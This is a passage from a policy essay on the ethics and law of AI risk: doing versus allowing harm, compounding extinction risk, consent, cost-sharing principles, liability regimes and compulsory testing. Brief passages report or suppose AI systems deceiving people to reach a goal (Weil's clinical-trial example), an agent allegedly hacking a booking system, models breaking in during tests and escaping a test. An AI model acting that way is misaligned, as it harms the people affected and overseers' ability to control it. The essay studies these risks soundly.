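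Simpler replies do not work well. Being unable to foresee who will die doesn't excuse the driver. Unruh gives the example of someone who pours an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous, to show that people can have a duty to avoid harm whose details they cannot predict. The length of the chain from the drive to the deaths doesn't excuse the driver either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box with millions of mysterious mechanisms inside and a button that, when pressed, kills a person in the front row. The complexity of the machine makes no difference to whether the presser killed them. Unruh permits small everyday risks, but that permission doesn't cover this case, because the drive is nearly certain to lead to somebody's death eventually.

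Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a more promising reply. If an action does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as the driver can tell, the trip is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them. The deaths it causes therefore count no more than those that staying at home would allow, and the driver may go shopping. Speeding past a school does raise the children's risk, so the stricter duty still applies.

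This reply fits the idea that the duty not to harm depends on what a victim could complain about, since nobody could complain beforehand that the trip endangered them. But Kamm's ambulance case is also a problem for Unruh, because the ambulance lowers everyone's risk and what it does still seems wrong. Judging each later step separately may help here too, because the ambulance driver meets a pedestrian whose death braking could prevent, while the shopper never meets the distant victims.

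An AI developer could not rely on Unruh's reply just by showing that its model would save as many people as it killed. Suppose a model raises everyone's chance of dying in an attack by 1 in 100,000 and lowers cancer patients' chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. The patients are better off, but their healthy neighbours are at greater risk, so the developer still owes the neighbours the stricter duty.

### A taxi and a bridge

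Häggström argues that the leading AI companies are imposing a risk that nobody could justify. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift ahead. Any sensible passenger would refuse if the driver offered to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He describes three main differences between them:

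- The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate for an AI catastrophe.
- Far more is at stake with AI, including the benefits, but a catastrophe could kill eight billion people instead of four.
- The taxi driver asked the passengers for permission, while Altman asked almost nobody.

Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is clear for the number of lives and the lack of permission, but less clear for the missing estimate, because the true risk could be much lower than 1%. Häggström answers that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and doubts that the companies' tests can show otherwise.

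He grants that some risks are too small to worry about, and he would not object if GPT-5 had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of ending civilisation. But one chance in a million of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If a death that a developer causes counts ten times as much as one it fails to prevent, the model would have to save 80,000 lives to make up for this risk.

OpenAI has since released GPT-5, and no such catastrophe followed. This does not show that the release was justified, because someone who takes a 10% risk of disaster will still avoid disaster nine times out of ten.

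The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people state the highest risk of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. He calls this number a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that AI might save humanity from some of the many other things that threaten it.

Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against allowing the same risk for each new model, because the risks add up. If every release independently had a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

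| Number of releases | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 20 | 33.2% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 50 | 63.6% |

Extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700. With several companies releasing models, it may not take long to reach 35.

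The risks are probably not independent. The total could be as low as 2% if the same reason made all 35 models dangerous or all 35 harmless, and it would be 70% if the risks never overlapped. The table is therefore not a forecast. Still, a company that considers only its next release could easily accept a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

### Very small probabilities

Häggström does not rely on the figure of 8,000 expected deaths alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can lead to strange results. The best-known example is the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth almost any sacrifice. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean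 ten billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for this calculation but thinks arguments about AI do not need it, because people alive today are already in danger.

A rule that avoids such results is hard to find. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2024) show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, meaning that we should sometimes give up enormous gains for a minute chance of something even greater. It may be timid, meaning that we should sometimes give up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

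A hypothetical series of trades shows how this happens. Someone who is certain to save one life can instead take a 99% chance of saving ten. This seems a good trade, and so does each later one that multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 trades, this person has given up the certainty of saving one life for about one chance in 500 million of saving an enormous number. To avoid this result, they must either refuse one of the trades, although it looks as good as the others, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

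MacAskill and Mogensen argue against solving the problem by ignoring every risk below some fixed probability. In their example, someone is about to press a button that has a probability just below this limit of killing one person, but then learns that it has the same probability of killing a million people instead. They clearly ought to reconsider pressing it, so any limit must depend on how many lives are at stake.

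These puzzles are a good reason not to treat 8,000 expected deaths as decisive, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a risk of 2%, which is twice the risk the taxi passengers refused. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk from AI at 10 to 25%. Someone who accepted that estimate couldn't excuse building AI on the grounds that philosophers disagree about tiny probabilities.

### Who can consent?

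If the taxi passengers agreed to the jump, some people would think the driver had done them no wrong. In medicine, a patient can stop an operation by withholding consent. If the same rule applied to large engineering projects, anyone affected could stop them. Even if only one person in 100,000 objected, a dam affecting a million people would face about ten vetoes.

Häggström concludes that informed consent is a poor model for such projects. He cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". But he thinks AI companies still need the democratic consent of the population, which would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition had been met.

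A vote doesn't mean that everyone has consented. If two of the three passengers vote to jump, the third still hasn't agreed to risk their life. The best argument for voting is that people sometimes have to share one decision, as they do with the risk of extinction, which nobody can opt out of. A government could hold a separate vote on whether to accept a certain level of risk, or require an elected body to approve the most dangerous projects. Either would show what people had agreed to better than a general election, in which they also vote on taxes and schools.

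An American vote would still leave out about 96% of the people whom an AI catastrophe could kill. Häggström wants regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon after. A treaty is probably the closest most people elsewhere could come to giving consent, although many governments are not accountable to their citizens.

Even a worldwide majority could treat a minority unfairly, for instance by voting to store toxic waste beside the minority's homes. Voting therefore works best with Hansson's or Frick's test, so that the people who bear the risk also share the benefits. Voters would also need the power to reverse their decision as evidence came in, just as a patient can withdraw from a long course of treatment.

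### Depending on someone else's decision

Douglas and colleagues ask who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. When one person fills all three roles, as a solo mountaineer does, nobody else needs to object. But when different people fill these roles, those exposed to the risk depend on whoever decides about it.

The philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue that such dependence can become domination, which means being subject to another's arbitrary power. This happens if the people exposed to a risk are less powerful than the decision-maker and cannot limit or control the risk. In one example, a company runs driverless taxis in a suburb. The passengers chose to ride, and the company is accountable to them, but other road users never agreed to share the streets with its cars. Beyond relying on traffic laws and campaigning for a ban, they can do little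 about how the cars drive.

This complaint would apply even if the taxis were safer than human drivers. Pedestrians' safety would still depend on the company's goodwill, because the company could later change its software to save its passengers time by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

Douglas and colleagues add that a decision-maker who benefits from a risk without being exposed to it may take too many chances. This concern applies to an AI developer whose model might help criminals rob strangers. It applies less to extinction, which would also kill the developer's managers. But the taxi driver at the bridge would also die in a crash, and still has no right to jump without asking.

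Douglas and colleagues rely on laws and on the decision-maker's own ethical responsibilities to keep dependence from turning into domination. A company, for example, is obliged to reduce the risks it controls and to account for its decisions to the people exposed to those risks. But a responsibility that nobody can enforce gives these people little protection. If a developer can drop its promise to test its models whenever a competitor gets ahead, the public still depends on the developer's goodwill. A rule that the developer cannot change by itself would give people some control over the risk, even if they never had the chance to refuse it.

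## Who should pay to prevent harm from AI?

Rules that require developers to test and monitor their models do not settle who should pay for this work. A developer whose model might break into strangers' computers should clearly pay for the tests that would reveal this, just as drivers pay for their own brakes. But some precautions, such as a shared system for detecting AI-written malware, protect people from several companies' models at once, so someone has to decide how to split the cost.

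Philosophers such as Henry Shue, Simon Caney and Edward Page have debated who should pay to address climate change. Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) argues that three commonsense principles of fairness all imply that rich industrial countries should bear the initial cost of protecting the environment. The principles agree partly because the countries that had polluted most were also among the richest. The AI companies that contribute most to the risk of harm may not be among the richest, so it matters more which principle is right.

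### Four principles

Under the "polluter pays" principle in environmental law, whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. The principle follows naturally from the duty not to harm, since people in danger can complain that they would be safer without the polluter. It also gives companies a reason to create less risk. The main objection is that the polluter may be unable to pay. People who burned coal in the nineteenth century are dead, and an AI developer may go bankrupt after its model has spread around the world. Caney (2009) gives "polluter pays" an important role but thinks it has three limitations, and would supplement it with a modified version of the principle that those who can afford to pay should do so.

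Another possibility is to charge whoever benefits. It seems unfair for a company to keep the profits from a risky activity and leave the danger to its neighbours. This principle also covers people who inherited wealth from dead polluters. According to *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, it entered the climate debate in response to objections to making polluters pay, but this move from one principle to the other is unjustified. One reason to doubt the principle is that someone can gain from a harm without contributing to it. A baker may sell more bread after a rival's shop burns down, but this doesn't make the baker responsible for the fire. Benefiting alone therefore supports at most a duty to prevent harm. The case for charging customers is stronger when their payments keep a dangerous model on the market, because they are then helping to sustain the risk.

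One way to share out the duty to prevent harm is to charge whoever can best afford it. This works even if nobody caused the danger or the culprit has disappeared, and it puts the burden on those it hurts least. But a contributor to the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (2021) objects that if the cost has nothing to do with who caused the problem, it is unclear why the rich owe it. The contributor adds that the principle may discourage useful behaviour. For example, a developer that had saved a large reserve in case of accidents would owe more than one that had spent everything on faster chips.

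In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, Knight objects that Caney's combination of principles does not distinguish emissions that are easy to avoid from those that are hard to avoid, and requires very little of poor people even when they created the costs. The objection seems right for companies, since a small developer that skips a check that costs $10,000 is not excused by having richer competitors.

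In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to charge whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply, which gives them a reason to avoid it. But the cheapest avoider may be the victim. A hospital might be able to block an AI-assisted attack for less than the developer would spend on preventing misuse, even though the hospital did not create the danger. Calabresi's principle is more convincing about who should take a precaution than about who should pay for it. A cheapest avoider that created the risk must act because of its duty not to harm, but a bystander has only a duty to prevent harm, and others may owe it the cost of the precaution.

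### Dividing $100 million

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have to share the $100 million cost of a system that detects attacks that use their models. Alder creates 60% of the risk but has 30% of the revenue and 20% of the assets. The figures are 30%, 50% and 30% for Birch, and 10%, 20% and 50% for Cedar.

| Who should pay | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever creates the risk | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
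| Whoever benefits (measured by revenue) | $30 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| Whoever can best afford it (measured by assets) | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |

Each company pays the most under a different principle, so each can find a respectable argument for charging one of the others.

The party that creates the most risk may not be the one that can do the work most cheaply. Suppose Birch could run the system for $70 million because it already handles most of the relevant internet traffic. Birch should then run it, but if Birch also had to pay for it, Alder would pay nothing for a danger it mostly created. If the three split the $70 million by risk, Alder would pay $42 million, Birch $21 million and Cedar $7 million. Each would pay less than its share of the original bill.

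Risk is the best starting point here because the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to prevent harm. Ability to pay can then determine who covers any shortfall. If Alder could pay only $45 million of its $60 million share, Birch and Cedar could divide the missing $15 million in proportion to their assets. Birch would pay about $35.6 million in total and Cedar about $19.4 million. Cedar would have a fair complaint, though, if Alder were short of money because it had just paid its investors a large dividend.

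If the system protected people only from other companies' models, none of the three would have created the risk, and dividing the cost by risk would make no sense. Even when it does make sense, it is hard to do, because somebody has to estimate each company's share of the danger, while accountants can measure revenue and assets. Alder also has a reason to dispute the estimate, since it has $60 million at stake.

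### Who really pays?

The company that receives the bill may pass it on to its customers, workers or investors. If Alder has 10 million subscribers, it could recover its $60 million by charging each of them $6 more a year. It could also cut 200 jobs that cost $300,000 each, or pay its investors less.

Competition affects which of these Alder chooses. If all its rivals face similar costs, subscribers can't escape a price rise by switching. If only Alder has to pay, many subscribers will leave when it raises its price, so its investors and workers will probably bear more of the cost.

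Passing some of the cost to customers can be fair, since they benefit from the model and a higher price gives them a reason to choose a safer one. But it can defeat the purpose of charging those who can best afford to pay. If Cedar pays $50 million because it is rich and recovers the money from students and small shops, the charge has fallen on people who may have very little. Anyone who wants the rich to pay therefore has to consider which people will bear the charge, as well as the company's assets. A progressive income tax puts the cost on rich people more reliably than a charge on large companies does.

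### What experts and companies say

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who was responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

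The experts rated seven groups on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- **obligation:** how far the group should lead efforts to deal with the risk
- **capability:** how far it has the skills and resources to do so
- **causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, grouped together, also received 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

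The experts agreed most about who had primary responsibility and less about who had moderate responsibility. For example, they disagreed about companies that supply data or computing power. Saeri and colleagues attribute such disagreements mainly to values, such as how much remote causes should count compared with direct ones, so better data would not resolve them.

The ratings are good evidence that these experts expect developers and governments to lead, but much weaker evidence about who should pay, because the definition combines reasons that belong to different principles. Causal influence is a reason to charge whoever creates the risk, while capability is a reason to turn to whoever can act cheaply or afford the cost. A government could score 5 mainly because only it can pass laws, and a developer because it built the model. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about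 the three parts separately. They also warn that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried about AI. That could easily inflate their estimates of danger, but it is less clear why it would change their views on who should act.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, compares these ratings with what large companies say in public. It covers 539 documents from 200 companies: the world's 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model marked passages in which a company recognized one of the 24 risks, and people checked the results.

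Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts held them most responsible for than other risks. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only two acknowledged that it might act against human goals. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger of racing to release AI at the expense of safety.

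The survey covered only publicly traded companies, so it left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which may discuss such risks more openly. A company can also manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. Still, it is harder to charge companies for the risks they create when they don't disclose them. If a government relied on voluntary statements, it would charge the most candid companies the most. Compulsory reporting might help. According to research cited in the survey, British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the United Kingdom required them to disclose emissions in their annual reports.

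### Ways to collect the money

A government can make companies pay before anyone gets hurt, afterwards, or both.

| Method | What the company pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | A yearly charge based on the risk it creates | Rewards a company for reducing the risk | Somebody must estimate the risk |
| Tax | A share of its profits or sales | Easy to measure | A careful company pays as much as a careless one |
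| Compensation fund | Regular contributions | Victims need not win a lawsuit | One company's carelessness costs all the others |
| Insurance | A premium | Insurers have a reason to check on safety | Insurers can't cover the largest disasters |
| Liability | Damages after it harms someone | The company can use its own knowledge to choose precautions | It can't pay more than it has |

The method of charging companies partly determines which principle applies. A fee based on risk charges whoever creates the risk, while a sales tax comes closer to charging whoever benefits. Under a sales tax, Birch would pay more than Alder even though Birch creates half as much risk.

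Compensation funds can be much cheaper to run than lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money that American courts award for injuries, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. The American fund for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% of its money to victims. But a fund that charges every developer the same rate gives none of them much reason to be careful. To give them more reason, it would have to charge more to developers with worse safety records, which requires the same estimates as setting a fee.

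Insurers make such estimates for a living, and they can refuse to cover a developer that skips its tests. But they have little experience of AI disasters, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made it easier for victims of nuclear accidents to collect compensation, but capped what the power companies would have to pay. A cap makes insurance possible, but it also gives a company no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

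### When the harm is bigger than the company

Even if no law caps a company's liability, the company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. If the developer is worth $500 billion, the disaster would bankrupt it, but its expected loss is only $0.5 billion a year. Other people bear the remaining nine tenths of the expected harm.

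Now suppose the developer could remove the risk by spending $2 billion a year. This would be a bargain for society, but the developer would save only $0.5 billion by doing it. It would also have no financial reason to care if the possible harm grew from $5 trillion to $50 trillion, since it would go bankrupt either way.

A fee can get around this limit because the developer pays it before the disaster. A company worth $500 billion could pay $5 billion a year, and it would spend $2 billion to remove the risk if that ended the fee. But if the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the correct fee would be only $0.5 billion, and nobody can currently estimate such chances with much confidence. The fee also could not compensate everyone. Ten years of fees would total about $50 billion, or 1% of the damage, so the money would probably do more good if it were spent on prevention.

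The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to solve the problem by charging developers for near misses. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil imagines a drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. When the system can't find enough volunteers honestly, it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the incident shows that its system would deceive people to reach a goal, which might have caused far greater harm. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, to reflect that larger risk.

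This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. In the $5 trillion example, if there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster, or about one a year, an extra $5 billion for each would cover the full expected harm. If there were only ten for every disaster, or about one a century, the company would have to pay an extra $500 billion for each, which is everything it owns. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with medicines.

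A more immediate problem is that companies can hide near misses. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of paying damages discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm. Anthropic, for example, discovered its models' break-ins by searching its own test records. If finding them could have cost the company billions in punitive damages, it would have had a strong reason not to search. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or report the harm they do, but this would help only when somebody else eventually finds out about the harm.

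### Must the victim prove carelessness?

Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan regards this as the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, and Weil thinks they should treat frontier AI the same way.

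Weil's main reason is that courts usually ask narrow questions about care. When an SUV runs someone over, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large vehicle. Weil expects them to ask whether a developer used standard safety methods, not whether it should have released a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Ramakrishnan replies that courts are free to find the release of such a model careless in itself. People generally accept the risks of driving, but nobody has agreed to accept the risks of unpredictable AI in the same way.

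Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that strict liability matters most for people who never chose to deal with a developer, because they can't influence it by going elsewhere, as unhappy customers can. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a minor example from Australia. A user asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place could not have avoided this by choosing a different agent. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill for such cases. Under the bill, the developer would pay if an AI system did something that would be a legal wrong for a human, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

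In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technology, published a model bill titled *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It proposes strict liability for the worst cases only. The bill would apply if, within a year, a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Only companies that train or control general-purpose models built with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would be liable. Universities, ordinary users and startups that only use these models would be exempt.

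If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide it among themselves according to how much each had contributed. A solvent company might therefore have to pay for a bankrupt one, much as Cedar did for Alder. A developer that published its model's weights would also be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by altered versions. This fits the argument that developers must take precautions before they give up control.

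The bill would help victims who can't prove that a developer was careless because they can't see inside its laboratory. But a company still couldn't pay more than it owns. The bill's thresholds also exclude most of the incidents that interest Weil. Deceiving a few dozen patients would be a warning of something worse, but it would not count as a catastrophe, so the victims would have to rely on existing law.

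Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, partly because AI often benefits people who never pay the developer. Suppose a user asks for computer code that has many harmless uses but could also help an attacker. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the damage from any attack but gain almost nothing from the benefits to others, so it might refuse even when the request was probably harmless. Weil answers that the government could subsidize useful AI. Ramakrishnan doubts this would help, because a general subsidy gives the developer no reason to answer that particular request.

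Ramakrishnan also argues that companies have a stronger reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt them. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three levels of safety work. The table shows what each level would cost the developer under strict liability.

| Safety work | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Company's expected loss | Company's total cost |
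|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Comprehensive safety work is best for society because it costs $190 million more than basic work and prevents another $1.8 billion of expected harm. But under strict liability, basic work is cheapest for the company.

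Negligence changes this if courts accept advanced work as reasonable care. The company can then spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for basic work. If courts demanded comprehensive work, avoiding liability would cost the company $200 million, so a company that cared only about money would do basic work and risk bankruptcy. A stricter standard might therefore lead the company to do less safety work. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence would also give the company a significant reason to choose comprehensive work, but these figures don't support that.

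Companies also care about their reputations, and their managers do not want to cause a disaster, so their incentives are stronger than those in the table. But Ramakrishnan agrees that liability of either kind is not enough. It can even make a company more reckless, because a developer that already expects a ruinous judgment may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan therefore wants governments to check developers' precautions before anyone gets hurt.

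Negligence will probably remain the rule in American courts for some time. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. Axios also reported that OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits in August 2026 over deaths and other harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT. In the European Union, a directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software.

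### Electricity and magic water

Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people. He objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model. Criminals use telephones and electricity, but their victims can't sue the telephone or power company. In his view, AI will support nearly everything people do, so a developer liable for every misuse would be paying for harms from across society.

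He illustrates this with a world in which humans are no more intelligent than other apes. Someone finds a spring whose water gives people full human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. A seller who had to pay for everything customers ever did with their intelligence would soon go out of business.

The example is a good argument against unlimited liability for misuse, but it does not show that the seller owes nothing. If one customer said they were planning a murder, the seller could refuse to serve them. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and close an attacker's account, whereas a power company can't tell what its electricity is used for. In these respects, a developer resembles an arms dealer more than a power company. Ball also points out that governments regulate many of these industries heavily. His comparison is therefore a better argument for replacing lawsuits with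 other obligations than for freeing developers from obligation.

Ball also has practical objections. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, which in AI cases will often be the original developer, even if a smaller company removed the safeguards. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so courts set few precedents. When cases do reach trial, juries may award very different amounts for similar injuries. One bad ruling could slow the whole American industry during its competition with China. These are real problems, but some apply to lawsuits in general, including those that have made cars and medicines safer.

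Ball would let developers choose to have private organizations, licensed by the government, inspect and certify their safety work. Victims could not sue certified developers over customers' misuse unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The public would gain if the inspections prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits does. But anyone the inspections failed to protect would lose their claim against the developer, and would bear the loss themselves unless the attacker could pay. A compensation fund paid for by certified developers would make this exchange fairer.

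### Costs that belong to the public

Some developers will never pay, even if the law requires it. A foreign company may own nothing in the country where its model does damage. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but a hostile government is unlikely to sign one, and governments can often claim immunity from lawsuits. If attackers use an altered copy of a free model, investigators may never discover who altered it.

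Hospitals and power grids need protection from these attacks too. Charging domestic developers for that protection would be unfair, because they did not create this part of the danger. The state has a special responsibility to protect its residents, and taxes can spread the cost according to what people can afford.

Suppose protecting hospitals costs $100 million a year, and half of the risk comes from Alder, Birch and Cedar. If they split their half in proportion to the risk each creates, Alder pays $30 million, Birch $15 million and Cedar $5 million. The public pays the other $50 million, which is $5 each for 10 million taxpayers. If investigators then found that the foreign attackers were using a model stolen from Alder because its security was poor, Alder should take over part of the public's share, since it would have enabled those attacks.

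The public also has reason to pay for basic safety research. Once someone discovers a better way to control AI models, every developer can use it, so each has a reason to wait for the others to do the work. Weil suggests funding this research through prizes and government grants. But taxpayers should not pay for a developer's ordinary tests of its own model, any more than they pay for the brakes on a haulage company's lorries. Otherwise the developer would keep the profits while taxpayers paid for part of its duty not to harm.

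Liability also can't deal with harms that are spread too widely for anyone to sue over, such as interference in an election. And some victims will have a good claim against a developer that is bankrupt or that nobody can identify. The United States taxes chemical and oil companies to help pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. A similar tax on AI companies could pay for a fund that compensates these victims promptly and recovers the money later if investigators find the developer. Taxpayers would still have to add to the fund after a very large disaster, because the industry couldn't afford to cover trillions of dollars of damage.

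## Should testing and monitoring of frontier AI be compulsory, and how much is enough?

Compensation comes too late for people killed in a disaster, so governments may have to check models before anyone gets hurt, as Weil and Ramakrishnan both accept. Governments could do this by requiring developers to test their models, monitor them after release and show someone else that they have done both.

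The argument for compulsion has five steps:

1. Developers must take care that their models do not harm other people.
2. Others may compel developers to fulfil this duty.
3. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has taken care unless they can see inside the company.
4. Competition penalizes developers that take more care than their rivals.
5. So the state may require developers to prove that they have taken care.

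### Does the argument work?

The first step follows from the duty not to harm, at least when the danger comes from the developer's own model. People who think causing harm is no worse than failing to prevent it can accept this step too, but they would demand a precaution only if the harm it prevented outweighed its cost. People who think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to prevent harm would sometimes demand a precaution even when its cost was greater. If safety work were only aid to strangers, a developer would owe no more than a moderate sacrifice.

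The second step is plausible for dangers that a developer creates. Few people object when the police stop a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone. The step is less certain if safety work is a form of aid, since Valentini and Barry disagree about whether every duty to help is enforceable. Even if the duty to do safety work is not enforceable, a government might use taxes to pay a public laboratory to run the tests.

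The argument also moves from a duty to take care to a duty to prove that one has taken care, which the first two steps do not justify. People don't regularly have to prove to the police that they haven't assaulted anyone, yet many countries require motorists to have their brakes inspected, even if they maintain them perfectly. The difference is that a victim notices an assault, whereas a pedestrian can't see that a car's brakes are worn until it fails to stop. The demand for proof therefore depends heavily on the third step.

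Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) defend that step in *Catastrophic Liability*, arguing that AI companies reveal so little about their tests and internal rules that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to verify the companies' safety claims. Anyone with an account can try to make a released model misbehave, but outsiders can't examine a model that a company uses only internally or read test results that it keeps to itself.

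Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, adds that users cannot inspect a developer's tests or monitoring either, and gives a separate reason for oversight. A company that builds an assistant for advice or companionship invites people to rely on it for months while controlling how it behaves. Lange argues that this makes the company a fiduciary, which must look after users' interests as a trustee would. The company can breach this duty even if no user comes to harm. The duty is a good reason to monitor such products whether or not causing harm is worse than allowing it, but it protects users, not strangers a user might attack.

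Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also support the fourth step in *From Principles to Rules*, where they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. In a hypothetical example of how they could differ, testing would cost each of two companies $20 million, and skipping the tests would expose each to $50 million in expected losses from accidents. If only one company tests, it releases its model late and loses $300 million in sales to the other.

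| | Its rival tests | Its rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | Loses $20 million | Loses $320 million |
| The company skips the tests | Gains $250 million | Loses $50 million |

A company that cares only about money does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. But if both skip, each loses $50 million instead of $20 million, so a law requiring both to test leaves both better off. The pressure to skip is weaker for real companies than in the table, because they also have reputations to protect and some customers will wait for a safer model. Still, the example may help explain why a developer would ask for regulation. An analysis by the California Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters of the AI safety bill the state passed in 2025. Large companies may also welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

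The third and fourth steps are factual claims, so their truth doesn't depend on what one thinks about causing and allowing harm. The other steps change as follows.

| Step | If causing harm is worse than allowing it | If it is no worse | If safety work is only aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must take care | Yes, even at a high cost | Yes, if care prevents more harm than it costs | Yes, up to a moderate cost |
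| Others may compel them | Yes | Yes, if compulsion does more good than harm | Disputed |
| The state may demand proof | Yes, if the proof is useful and not out of proportion | Yes, if the benefits exceed the costs | Only cheap proof, or tests at public expense |

The case for compulsory testing does not depend on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. That distinction mainly affects how much developers can be required to spend on tests. The state's duty to protect people is a further reason to require proof of safety. Liability remains an alternative where a company could pay for the damage and victims could trace the harm to the company.

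### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union has the strictest rules in force. Under its AI Act, a model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", a danger that comes from the model's general abilities rather than from one particular use. According to Schuett and colleagues, the main duties of companies that provide such models are to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers.

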